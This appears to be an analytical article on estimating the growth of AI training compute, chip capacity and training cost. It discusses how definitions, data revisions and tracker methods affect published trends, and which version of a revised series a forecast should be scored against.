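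On this evidence, 5x a year is a reasonable description of compute growth in frontier language models from 2020 to mid-2025, but a poor basis for claims about 2026. Compute per released model has probably grown more slowly since mid-2025, at least at Anthropic, although a few undisclosed runs could have kept the largest run on trend. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run, due to start in January 2027, to take about 1.5e27 FLOP, down from an earlier guess of 6e27. The earlier guess was close to what 5x annual growth from Grok 4 would imply for that month, and the new one is about a quarter of that level.

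Developers could quickly resolve much of this uncertainty by disclosing their training compute. Ritchie notes that they must already know it for regulatory reporting and could publish it the same day. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute. Combined with an estimate of the company's total capacity, this would narrow the range of compute estimates for its training runs. A published total for each model would help far more, and would let Epoch AI check its past estimates against true values for the models where those estimates are least certain.

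## What is counted as training compute

A series can also change because the meaning of the quantity changes. Sometimes the people who maintain the series redefine it, and sometimes developers change how they train models while the definition stays the same. Until recently, nearly all the compute used to train a language model went into one long run, so it hardly mattered which other stages an analyst counted. Now it matters a great deal, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that researchers have not agreed on what to include.

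### What an analyst could include

Every definition covers pre-training, the first stage of training. Post-training follows, and includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected examples. Developers may also spend compute generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. If a developer starts from an existing model, an analyst has to decide whether to count the compute used to train that model. Experiments and failed runs produce no part of the finished model, but the developer might not have been able to build it without them.

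The choice can change a value several hundredfold. AlphaGo Zero has two recorded values, 6.5e20 FLOP and more than 1e23, and they probably differ in scope. DeepMind reported that it trained the largest version of the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions. One pass through that network takes about 3.4e10 FLOP, and a training step takes three times as much per position:

3.1e6 × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4e10 = 6.5e20 FLOP

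But the positions came from 29 million games that the program had played against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. At about 200 moves a game, playing them took

2.9e7 × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4e10 = 3.2e23 FLOP

That is nearly 500 times as much, so AlphaGo Zero is an outlier only if the analyst counts the games.

### Epoch AI's definition

Epoch AI defines its main field, training compute, as the compute used for pre-training plus fine-tuning. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's page on how staff work out missing values, the figure also includes the compute used to train any pre-trained base model that the developer used as a component. Separate fields give the fine-tuning compute and the base model's name. No field covers the compute used for experiments or for generating synthetic data.

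The separate fields are mostly empty. In November 2026, 1,429 of the 3,731 models had a value for training compute, and 260 had one for fine-tuning compute. An analyst who wanted a series for pre-training alone could therefore subtract fine-tuning compute for at most 18% of the models with known training compute.

Training compute includes the base model's compute, so a model fine-tuned in 2026 from a 2024 base enters the series as a 2026 model with mostly 2024 compute, which lowers the recent end of the trend. Anyone who adds up the compute of several models built on the same base counts that base several times. The training time field leaves out time spent on a previously published base model, so dividing compute by training time can make a cluster look much larger than it was.

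Epoch AI added fields for fine-tuning compute and base models in November 2023, and its guide from early 2024 already defined training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning. Its changelog records no change of scope after that, but post-training has grown from a negligible share of training compute to a substantial one.

Pre-training most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training them. Erben and colleagues report that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase the post-training compute of reasoning models tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would catch up in eight months, and after that it could grow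 only as fast as the whole budget.

Estimates often leave out post-training compute. Multiplying a model's parameters by its pre-training tokens gives only pre-training compute, even when the definition of training compute includes post-training. In the earlier example of 60 models whose compute grows 5x a year, suppose the values for the last ten omit post-training. If post-training was a fifth of those models' total compute, the fitted growth falls to 4.85x a year, and if it was half, to 4.5x.

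### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, counts as a fall in training compute on one definition and probably as growth on another. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier. Its article gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5.

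New post-training methods made the smaller run possible. Around September 2024, developers found that tripling post-training compute could help at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In an example from Epoch AI that uses round numbers, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million, so the final run costs about a ninth as much. The size of the saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

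The actual cost of GPT-4.5 was probably higher than in the illustration. Using the same method as before, we can combine Epoch AI's ranges for its cluster size and training time with a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour to get an estimate of about $390 million, with an 80% range of $200 million to $750 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had too little time, post-training data and compute for experiments. Experiments take longer on larger models, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

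OpenAI also paid for the experiments outside the final run. Its spending on compute for research and development (R&D) rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI infers that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

| Definition | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | About $390 million | Less, but no figure | Fall |
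| OpenAI's R&D compute for the year | About $5 billion (2024) | About $9 billion (2025, projected) | Growth of 1.8x |

If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, the second row grew about 2.5x in FLOP. That row covers everything OpenAI was developing, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-5. The fall in the first row is better supported, but it does not mean OpenAI was using less compute to make progress.

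Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of pre-training data or reinforcement learning tasks prevented it.

### What final-run series leave out

OpenAI's 2024 figures give an idea of how much compute is left out of a series that counts only final training runs. Epoch AI took them from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. OpenAI put training compute at $3 billion and compute for running its models at $1.8 billion. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and total R&D compute to $5 billion. Assuming four years would bring the total to $7 billion.

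Epoch AI compares this with the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Apart from GPT-4.5, the largest were probably GPT-4o, at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, and the video generator Sora Turbo, at 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. If each run used the amount of compute in the middle of its range, and chips cost $2 an hour and ran at 35% utilization, the final runs of the models that Epoch AI names would have cost about $470 million in total, or 9% of the $5 billion. At the top of every range, they would have cost about $1.8 billion, or a little over a third. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, trial runs and models that OpenAI never released.

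OpenAI's own training category includes some of this money, since $3 billion would have paid for roughly 90 runs the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI combines training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

Adding up the training compute of a company's notable models is a poor way to estimate its total compute, and researchers who have tried it have been criticized for it. One such calculation implied that OpenAI used 1.3e25 FLOP for research across 2023 and 2024. That would have cost about $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

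A shortfall of this kind doesn't affect the estimated growth rate if it stays a constant proportion of the total. But the proportion seems to have changed with GPT-5, because OpenAI's total compute rose while the compute for its flagship model fell.

### The European Commission's rule

Regulators also need to define training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) told developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.

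| Compute used for | Epoch AI's main field | European Commission's rule for the 1e25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Training the base model | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | No stated rule | Included unless the data is public |
| Training a larger model to distill from | No stated rule | Excluded |
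| Training reward models | No stated rule | Excluded |
| Exploratory and failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |

Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A reward model is a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

The main difference is in synthetic data. The European Commission includes the samples that a developer generates and then discards, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If a model generates its own data and the developer keeps a share s of it, the total per parameter for each token kept is

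6 + 2/s

If a tenth of the samples are kept, the total is 26 FLOP, more than four times the 6 FLOP for training alone. The same training stage could therefore have a much higher compute figure under the EU rule than in a database that counts only the training steps.

In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI raised the related question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Under the guidelines, developers count the compute used to write the data, if the data is private, but not the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. A developer could use 1e26 FLOP to train a model it never releases, then distill it into a small one that stays below the threshold. Erben and colleagues warned that any fixed definition gives developers an incentive to design around it.

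For models below the systemic-risk category, the European Commission uses a narrower definition that counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters. As an illustration, the narrow definition would give roughly the lower of AlphaGo Zero's two recorded values, and the broad one would give roughly the higher.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but they guide the Commission's enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission may amend or withdraw them after a review, but the download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers only the version of 18 July 2025 and mentions no amendment.

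Developers have to estimate the total to within 30%, which is far more precise than most outside estimates of recent models, but they submit it confidentially. If they published their totals, as Ritchie suggests, trackers would have accurate values for a somewhat different quantity. Mixing those values with older estimates of pre-training compute would make growth look faster than it was.

### Joining an old series to a new one

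To connect two definitions, an analyst needs a period for which both measures exist. The ratio between them in that period,

r = C_new / C_old

gives the factor by which to multiply the older values. For OpenAI in 2024, the broad measure is $5 billion of R&D compute and the narrow one is about $470 million of final runs, so r is about 11. Without the overlap, a chart might run from $470 million of final runs in 2024 straight to $9 billion of R&D compute in 2025. It would show growth of 19x in a year in which R&D spending grew 1.8x.

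One overlapping year is enough to align the levels of the two series, but not their growth rates. Since log C_new = log C_old + log r, the slope of the new series equals the slope of the old one plus the slope of log r. If r doubled from one year to the next, the broad measure would grow by twice the factor that the narrow one did that year, and multiplying every older value by 11 would hide the difference. The analyst therefore needs both measures at two or more dates, preferably several years apart and for the same developers.

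Adding post-training to an old series is fairly easy. Before late 2024, post-training typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so the older values barely need adjusting and the overlap has to cover only the models released since. Adding experiments is much harder, because the data cover only one company in 2024, and the share of compute used for experiments in 2018 or 2020 may have been quite different. Until someone estimates that earlier share, final-run compute and total research compute belong on a chart as separate lines.

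## How trackers collect data and change what they measure

Epoch AI finds models one at a time, through papers and announcements, but estimates chip numbers mostly from companies' revenue. It revises both its model data and its chip data after publication, and documents the chip revisions much more fully.

### How models enter the database

To find older models, Epoch AI uses literature reviews, histories of AI, highly cited conference papers, the bibliographies of notable papers, and other people's datasets. For new models, staff supplement the weekly automated search by following the news, benchmarks, and leading developers' releases. They find prominent models within days this way but can miss less prominent ones for months.

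Coverage is uneven. These are the counts for 13 June 2026:

| Release date | Models in the database | Epoch AI's view of its coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2018 | 1,801 language, 536 vision | Most thorough, with a lag for the newest |
| 2010 to 2018 | 131 language, 152 vision | Fair |
| Before 2010 | 215 in all fields | Quite sparse |

The database has 14 times as many language models from after 2018 as from the eight years before. The field grew enormously, but staff also covered the later period more thoroughly, and the counts alone don't show how much each contributed to the increase. Most entries from before 2010 are notable models that appear in textbooks and reviews, so ordinary systems from that time are largely missing.

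Finding one overlooked model barely changes the estimated growth rate, but a targeted search can change it suddenly because it adds many similar models at once. If staff searched for every model above 1e25 FLOP, for example, nearly all the additions would be recent and large, since hardly any model was that large before 2023.

Adding 40 models from mid-2024, each with ten times the trend line's compute at that date, would raise the current growth rate for notable models from 4.7x a year to 4.9x. If the 40 models each had a tenth of the trend line's compute, as might happen if a tracker searched for smaller models from one country, the rate would fall to 4.5x. Either change is nearly as large as the differences between published versions of the estimate.

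A targeted search may explain why Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2024 rose so much between its 2025 and 2026 reports, especially for China. Anyone with copies of the database from the time of each report could test this by checking which models were added. Models added by a targeted search should be concentrated in particular countries or years, while routine additions should be spread over many.

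### What the changelogs record

In May 2026, the changelog for Epoch AI's model database had three entries. In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined its confidence grades as 90% intervals, so a grade in an older copy of the data may mean something different. In May 2025, it clarified the criterion for marking a model as frontier and changed a formula for power use. In July 2025, it extended the documentation from notable models to all models. None of the entries records a change to the notability criteria or shows how much a change affected the data.

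The changelogs for the chip data are much more informative. These are the main revisions from early 2026:

| Date | Revision | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Google moved to new generations of its TPU chips faster than assumed | 36% more TPU computing power, 5% more chips |
| 23 March | Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had | Estimate cut from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million |
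| 15 April | Staff had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in the data on chip owners | Total had been about 5% too high |
| 30 April | Staff added Nvidia chips smuggled into China to the data on chip owners | Not stated |

The first two revisions nearly cancel out in the world total, even though they raised the estimate for Google's chips by more than a third and cut the estimate for Amazon's by 44%. Based on the sales table that Epoch AI generated on 28 January, the TPU revision added about 0.8 million H100-equivalents and the Trainium2 revision removed about 0.7 million.

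The Trainium2 estimate was wrong because of one assumption, that two large data centers held about half of all the chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that the two sites held 1.3 million chips and, on that assumption, gave a plausible range of 2 to 3 million for the total. According to a note in the January table, staff were "relatively confident" that shipments had exceeded 2 million. Amazon's disclosure implies that the two sites held nearly all of the chips.

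Disclosures also limit how far the Nvidia estimates can drift. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives model estimates of 4.3 million and 2.5 million. When Epoch AI staff fixed an error in the Nvidia code, the Hopper estimate rose above Nvidia's own figure, so they raised the assumed prices, which returned the total almost to its previous level. Epoch AI recorded both changes, which an outsider would not have noticed by comparing the totals.

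Epoch AI publishes the code for its Nvidia, Google and AMD estimates in a repository called ai-chip-counts, and most of the Nvidia and Google rows in the January table record when the code produced them. An outsider with the table and the matching version of the code could probably reproduce the January estimates. This would not work for Amazon or Huawei, whose shipments staff estimate by weighing disclosures and analysts' reports. To reconstruct an earlier version of the model database, an outsider still needs a saved copy.

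### Three measures of chip capacity

Epoch AI's headline growth rate for chip capacity has been 2.3x, then 3.3x, then 2.5x a year. Each figure measures something different, so the changes between them don't show that growth sped up and then slowed down.

| Version | Chips covered | Quantity | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia series, with data to the end of 2024 | Nvidia | Total in use | Since 2019 | 2.3x |
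| January 2026 | Five designers | Sold each quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3x |
| October 2026 | Major designers | Sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x, after roughly 6x in 2023 |

The change from the first version to the second is the hardest to interpret, because the chips, the quantity and the period all changed at once. It is also easy to miss, because the January page describes its result as growth in "total available computing capacity" and Epoch AI explains only further down that it fitted the line to the chips sold each quarter.

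The total in use is a stock, and the amount sold in a period is a flow. They grow at the same rate only if sales have been growing at a steady rate for some time. In this invented example, sales jump sixfold in one year and then grow 2.5x a year. The stock at the start of the first year is 1.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock at end of year | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 2 | – |
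| 2 | 6 | 6x | 8 | 4x |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5x | 23 | 2.9x |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 60.5 | 2.6x |

The stock grows more slowly than sales during the surge, because it still includes the old chips. Afterwards it grows faster than sales for a while, because the surge has made each year's sales large compared with the older stock. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 show the same pattern, with the global stock tripling while newly installed capacity grew 2.7x.

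Different methods also explain some of the gap. For the Nvidia series, Epoch AI assumed that chips enter use three months after they are sold and last five years on average. It divided Nvidia's revenue among chip types using a dataset of known computing clusters, which covered perhaps 20% of the total. In this series, the capacity added each year barely rose in 2023 and then more than quadrupled in 2024. In the later sales data, the surge came in 2023. The assumed delay explains part of the difference, and the H100 may also have appeared late in the cluster data.

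### Checking the 3.3x figure

Epoch AI published the 3.3x rate on 9 January 2026, but the table now on that page dates from 28 January and includes the TPU revision. The headline and the data beneath it therefore come from different vintages. Fitting a line to the table's complete quarters, from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, gives these rates:

| Chips included | Growth a year |
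|---|---|
| Nvidia only | 3.3x |
| Nvidia and Google | 3.6x |
| All five designers | 3.9x |

The rate for all five designers is too high because the data for some of them starts late. Nvidia's figures begin in early 2022 and Google's in late 2022, but those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024. The total therefore jumps in the first quarter of 2024, partly because it starts to include chips that were already on sale. If Amazon, AMD and Huawei had always sold in proportion to Nvidia and Google, the true rate would be close to 3.6x.

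Epoch AI expected this gap to have a minimal effect because it put the three designers at less than 10% of production in that first quarter. In the January table, they account for 25%. Some of the excess comes from Trainium2. You et al. wrote that the chip became available in late 2024, but the table spreads half a million units evenly over the whole year. Even without Trainium2, the three designers' share is 18%.

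It is less clear why the published rate is only 3.3x when the table gives 3.9x, but the most likely reason is that the published fit included an unfinished quarter. The table's figures for the last quarter of 2025 include only about a month of Nvidia and Google sales, and adding that quarter to the fit lowers the rate for all five designers from 3.9x to 3.4x. This would also explain why the published 90% interval is so wide, at 2.7x to 4.1x. The complete quarters lie close to the fitted line, and the same method gives them an interval of about 3.5x to 4.3x. The version of the data that Epoch AI used on 9 January could show whether this explanation is right.

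Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* lists other approximations that matter less for the growth rate. Epoch counts chips when they are delivered, which can be some time before a data center switches them on, and does not subtract retired chips. It converts companies' fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming constant sales within each period. It calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the figures do not reflect how well the chips perform in practice.

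### The slowdown after 2023

The January table gives further evidence that growth really slowed after 2023. Nvidia's quarterly sales grew 5.8x between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, they grew 2.6x a year. Both rates cover only Nvidia's chips, so neither the late entry of other designers nor a change of measure can explain the slowdown.

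The slowdown was therefore already in the data when Epoch AI published its 3.3x rate. The choice of starting date matters for forecasts, because three years of growth at 3.3x a year multiplies sales by 36, compared with 16 at 2.5x.

It is uncertain whether growth has slowed further since 2024. By October 2026, Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but Epoch AI noted that the company's accounts to July included no Rubin sales. Sales of Google's chips are evidence against a slowdown. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If total sales grew 2.5x over the year to that quarter, they reached nearly 10 million H100-equivalents, and the increase in TPU shipments was about a tenth of that total.

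Some other hardware series are easy to confuse because they have similar growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months. The January headline gave the same doubling time for global capacity.

The next change of measure may already be under way. If the inference index introduced in November 2026 replaced H100-equivalents in the headline figure, the growth rate for the past year would jump even though the number of chips sold hadn't changed. So far, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page shows both rates side by side, so readers can see how much of the difference comes from the measure.

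### Training cost

The published growth rate for training cost has risen twice. Cottier and colleagues estimated growth of 2.4x a year since 2016, a doubling time of about nine and a half months. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gave a shorter doubling time, equivalent to 2.8x a year. By November 2026, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard was 3.5x, a doubling time of 6.6 months. The dashboard does not state the period or the models behind its cost figure, so outsiders have to infer why the rate changed.

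One way to estimate yearly growth in training cost is to divide yearly growth in training compute by the yearly gain in compute per dollar, which is about 1.4x on Stanford HAI's figures. The table applies this to three of Epoch AI's published growth rates for frontier compute.

| Frontier compute | Growth in compute | Implied growth in cost | Implied doubling time | Published cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
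| Top ten since 2018, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 3.3x | 2.4x | 9.7 months | 2.4x |
| Top ten since 2018, without them | 4.2x | 3.0x | 7.6 months | Eight months |
| Language models since 2020 | 5x | 3.6x | 6.5 months | 3.5x |

All three implied rates are close to the published ones. This suggests that the published rate of cost growth rose from 2.4x to 3.5x mainly because Epoch AI changed which models it counted, first by dropping the two Go programs and later by moving to language models since 2020. If so, the increase could have happened without developers raising their spending any faster than before.

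The match could be a coincidence. The original cost series starts in 2016, two years before the compute trends in the first two rows. Growth in compute per dollar has also been uneven. On the dashboard, it has averaged 1.49x a year since 2023, but there was almost no growth until mid-2024, followed by a rapid rise as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

There is also direct evidence that spending has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But these totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so we can infer little from them about the cost of a single training run. The change in which models are counted remains the better explanation for the higher rate, though some real acceleration since 2024 is quite possible.

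## Which version of a series a forecast should be scored against

The data that Stanford HAI used in March 2025 included 61 notable models for 2024, and the data it used eleven months later included 98. A forecast of 80 would have been 19 too high or 18 too low, depending on which count the evaluator used.

A forecast is scored against a revised series, but the forecaster worked from an earlier version of it. An evaluator who uses today's version for both the inputs and the outcome measures how well the method works with data that no forecaster had at the time.

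Economists have studied this problem for decades. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) compiled the main US economic series as they stood in the middle of every quarter since November 1965. The entry for August 1968, for example, contains the figures an economist would have seen that month. The work took eight years, partly because old publications often gave revised figures without dating the revisions.

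To see how much the version matters, they used a simple statistical model to forecast US output growth over the next year, making a new forecast each quarter from 1965. They fitted the model once to the data available at each date and once to the data as revised by August 1999, then measured both sets of forecasts against three outcomes. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

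| Outcome | Fitted to data of the time | Fitted to revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Value one year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last value before the next comprehensive revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| Value in August 1999 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

The choice of data used to fit the model made little difference over the whole period, although the gap reached about 0.2 points in some five-year stretches. The version of the outcome data used for scoring mattered more, changing the measured error of identical forecasts from 2.38 to 2.80. Croushore and Stark doubted that revised data would make so little difference with other kinds of model. A year later, *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Stark and Croushore, 2002) reported that forecast errors can look "deceptively lower" when researchers use the latest data instead of the data available at the time.

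### Four candidate outcomes

An evaluator could score a forecast against the first published value, the value after a fixed delay, the latest value, or a series rebuilt using the definition that applied at the time of the forecast.

The first published value is available soonest, and forecasters scored against it don't have to predict changes in statistical method, an advantage Croushore and Stark mention as an argument for using early data. But scoring against the first value can reward forecasters for sharing the tracker's mistakes. A forecaster who had correctly predicted Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would have scored badly against Epoch AI's first estimate of about 2.5 million.

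The latest value draws on the most evidence, but a score based on it is never final, because the series will be revised again. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page says its model database was last updated on 24 November 2026, and there will be more updates. The latest value also reflects every change of definition since the forecast. In 1995, official statistics showed US business investment growing 5.7% a year in the early 1990s. By 1999, the figure for the same years was 2.7%, largely because the government had changed how it combines the prices of different goods, which mattered a great deal for computers. An investment forecast made in 1989 should not be marked down because of that change.

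Scoring a forecast against the version available after a fixed delay gives the tracker time to correct its worst errors, and everyone still knows the scoring date in advance. The delay is hard to choose, because the series' definition may change during a long one. Stanford HAI's two counts for 2024 were only eleven months apart, but Epoch AI may have raised its citation threshold between them.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by rebuilding the series with the newest measurements while selecting models by the old rule. Epoch AI did this in 2024 when it applied its 2022 definition of large-scale models to new data and got growth of 3.7x a year, compared with 5.3x for the running top ten. Scoring a forecast made under one definition against the growth rate for the other would have been badly misleading. An evaluator can easily rerun a top-ten rule by ranking the models in the current file,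 even though Epoch AI now uses a top five, but can't rerun a staff member's judgement that a model was notable.

### News and noise

How long an evaluator should wait before scoring a forecast depends on why first estimates are wrong. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) describes two extreme cases. Let x be the first estimate and y the later one.

- With news, y = x + ν. The first estimate was the best possible forecast from the data then available, and the revision ν comes from information that arrived later. It is unrelated to x.
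- With noise, x = y + ε. The first estimate was the later value plus a measurement error ε, which is unrelated to y. The revision removes the error.

Each case leaves different traces in the revision, y − x:

| | News | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the revision with the first estimate | None | Negative |
| Correlation of the revision with the later estimate | Positive | None |
| Spread of the later estimates | Wider than the first | Narrower than the first |

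If first estimates are noisy, unusually high ones tend to come down and unusually low ones to go up, so an outsider can predict part of the revision. If revisions instead reflect only new information, nothing known when the first estimate was made predicts them.

Mankiw and Shapiro ran these tests on quarterly growth in US gross national product (GNP) from late 1975 to the end of 1982. The revisions were large. When an estimate made 15 days after a quarter ended showed no real growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would show growth of more than 2% a year. Yet the revisions were almost entirely news. They were uncorrelated with the early estimates and strongly correlated with the later ones, and the spread of the growth rates widened with successive estimates. Only the revision between the 45th and 75th days was slightly predictable, and it was small. With only 29 quarters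 of data, the tests could have missed a modest amount of noise.

The two cases lead to different choices of outcome. For a forecast f made before either estimate, the expected squared errors are related as follows, provided f is unrelated to ν and ε:

News: E(f − y)² = E(f − x)² + Var(ν)

Noise: E(f − x)² = E(f − y)² + Var(ε)

If revisions are news, scoring against a later estimate adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected error. The ranking stays the same on average but depends more on luck, so the first estimate is the better one to score against. The exception is when a forecaster knew something the statisticians did not, because only the later estimate gives credit for it. If revisions are noise, errors in the first estimate make the ranking depend more on luck, so it is better to score against the later one.

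Revisions to AI compute estimates are probably closer to noise. An estimator who wanted the best forecast would adjust an uncertain figure toward the typical value for models of that date, and would adjust less certain figures more. Epoch AI's usual methods don't make this adjustment, so any error in the inputs carries over in full to the estimate. The cut in Gemini 1.0 Ultra's estimate from 9e25 to 5e25 FLOP looks like noise because a very high value came down, but one case is not enough to establish a pattern. Anyone with saved copies of the database could test this by checking whether models first recorded far above the trend were later revised down.

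Counts of recent models fit neither case, because their revisions do not average zero. The count for 2023 also rose between the same two editions of Stanford HAI's report, from 105 to 119. Recent counts tend to rise, so a forecaster should give a lower number if the forecast will be scored against the first count than if it will be scored against a later one. Whoever writes the question therefore has to specify the version before anyone answers it.

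The comparison with economics has limits. In the period that Mankiw and Shapiro studied, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) made its estimates at fixed intervals before and after the end of each quarter, normally revised the previous three years every July, and overhauled definitions about every five years. It also maintained a series on constant definitions, which let Mankiw and Shapiro set definitional changes aside. Epoch AI's file changes daily, its changelog omits the change in the citation threshold, and an evaluator who wants constant definitions has to build that series themselves. Every quarter also gets a GDP figure, but a model may never get a compute estimate, which leaves no first value to use.

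These differences make it harder to copy the best practice in economics. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* has an 11-page specification of the variables that participants forecast and 62 pages of further documentation, last updated in August 2026. The bank's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* comes with files that list each projection beside the value used to score it, so outsiders can check the scores. The files also include simple benchmark forecasts, such as a forecast of no change.

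For most questions about AI inputs, the best default is to score forecasts against the estimate for the target date as it stands a year later, using the definition in force when the question opened. Waiting a year gives outsiders time to improve a hurried first estimate, and fixing the definition keeps forecasters from being scored on changes they could not foresee. A year is probably long enough for the largest models, which staff add within days of release, but not for counts of all notable models, since the 2023 count was still rising more than a year after 2023 ended.

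### Trend baselines and the data of the time

Evaluators often compare forecasters with a simple rule such as extending the current trend. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, a mix of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025, and individual participants had not beaten a trend extrapolation. That comparison is fair only if the trend uses data that participants could have seen.

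In 2024, Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from that of GPT-3, released in May 2020. For Gemini Ultra, growth of 4x and 5x a year gave 4e25 and 8e25 FLOP, on either side of Epoch AI's estimate of 5e25. But Epoch AI had fitted those growth rates to data that included both models, which partly explains the good match.

Epoch AI also considered projections based on the growth rates for models released before GPT-3, which were 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. This is a fairer test, and Epoch AI judged the projections, though their range was much wider, still reasonably consistent with the two models. But the test still relied on hindsight, because the list of models, their compute estimates and the top-ten rule all came from 2024. Some of the older models may have counted as notable only because of citations they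 received after 2020.

The next table projects training compute from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP to March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, using those two growth rates and three that researchers published earlier. The last column shows each projection divided by Epoch AI's estimate of 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4.

| Growth rate | Published | Growth a year | Projected FLOP | Projection / estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
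| OpenAI's fifteen systems | 2018 | 11.5x | 2.8e26 | 14 |
| Heim's dataset, from 2012 | 2021 | 3.8x | 1.3e25 | 0.6 |
| Large-scale models from 2016 | 2022 | 2.3x | 3e24 | 0.2 |
| Notable models to June 2020 | 2024 | 3.2x | 8e24 | 0.4 |
| Frontier models to June 2020 | 2024 | 6.9x | 7e25 | 3 |

OpenAI's rate was the only one of these available when GPT-3 came out, and it would have given a projection 14 times too high. Epoch AI's check makes trend extrapolation look more accurate than it would have been for someone using the rate published at the time. A careful forecaster would have made a smaller error, because GPT-3 was already far below OpenAI's trend line.

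The 2018 trend would have produced too high a forecast even with better data. Sevilla and colleagues' later fit to the same years, equivalent to growth of 9.5x a year, would still have given a projection eight times too high.

A real-time test for 2020 would need the compute estimates published by then, but Heim's dataset dates from 2021 and the database behind the current figures dates from 2022. For an earlier date, someone would have to reconstruct the evidence from old papers and posts, much as most of Croushore and Stark's data was typed in from old statistical publications.

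### Forecasts of levels and forecasts of growth

A forecaster can predict how much compute the largest model will use or how fast that amount will grow. The two forecasts are equivalent until someone revises the starting value.

Suppose that in February 2024 a forecaster took Gemini Ultra's recorded 9e25 FLOP as the starting point and expected the largest training run to grow 4x a year for two years. The forecast is 9e25 × 16 = 1.44e27 FLOP. Epoch AI later lowers the starting value to 5e25 FLOP. The table shows two possible outcomes.

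| Outcome after two years | Error in the level forecast | Growth from the revised start | Growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8e26 FLOP | 1.8 times too high | 4x a year | Correct |
| 1.44e27 FLOP | None | 5.4x a year | Too low |

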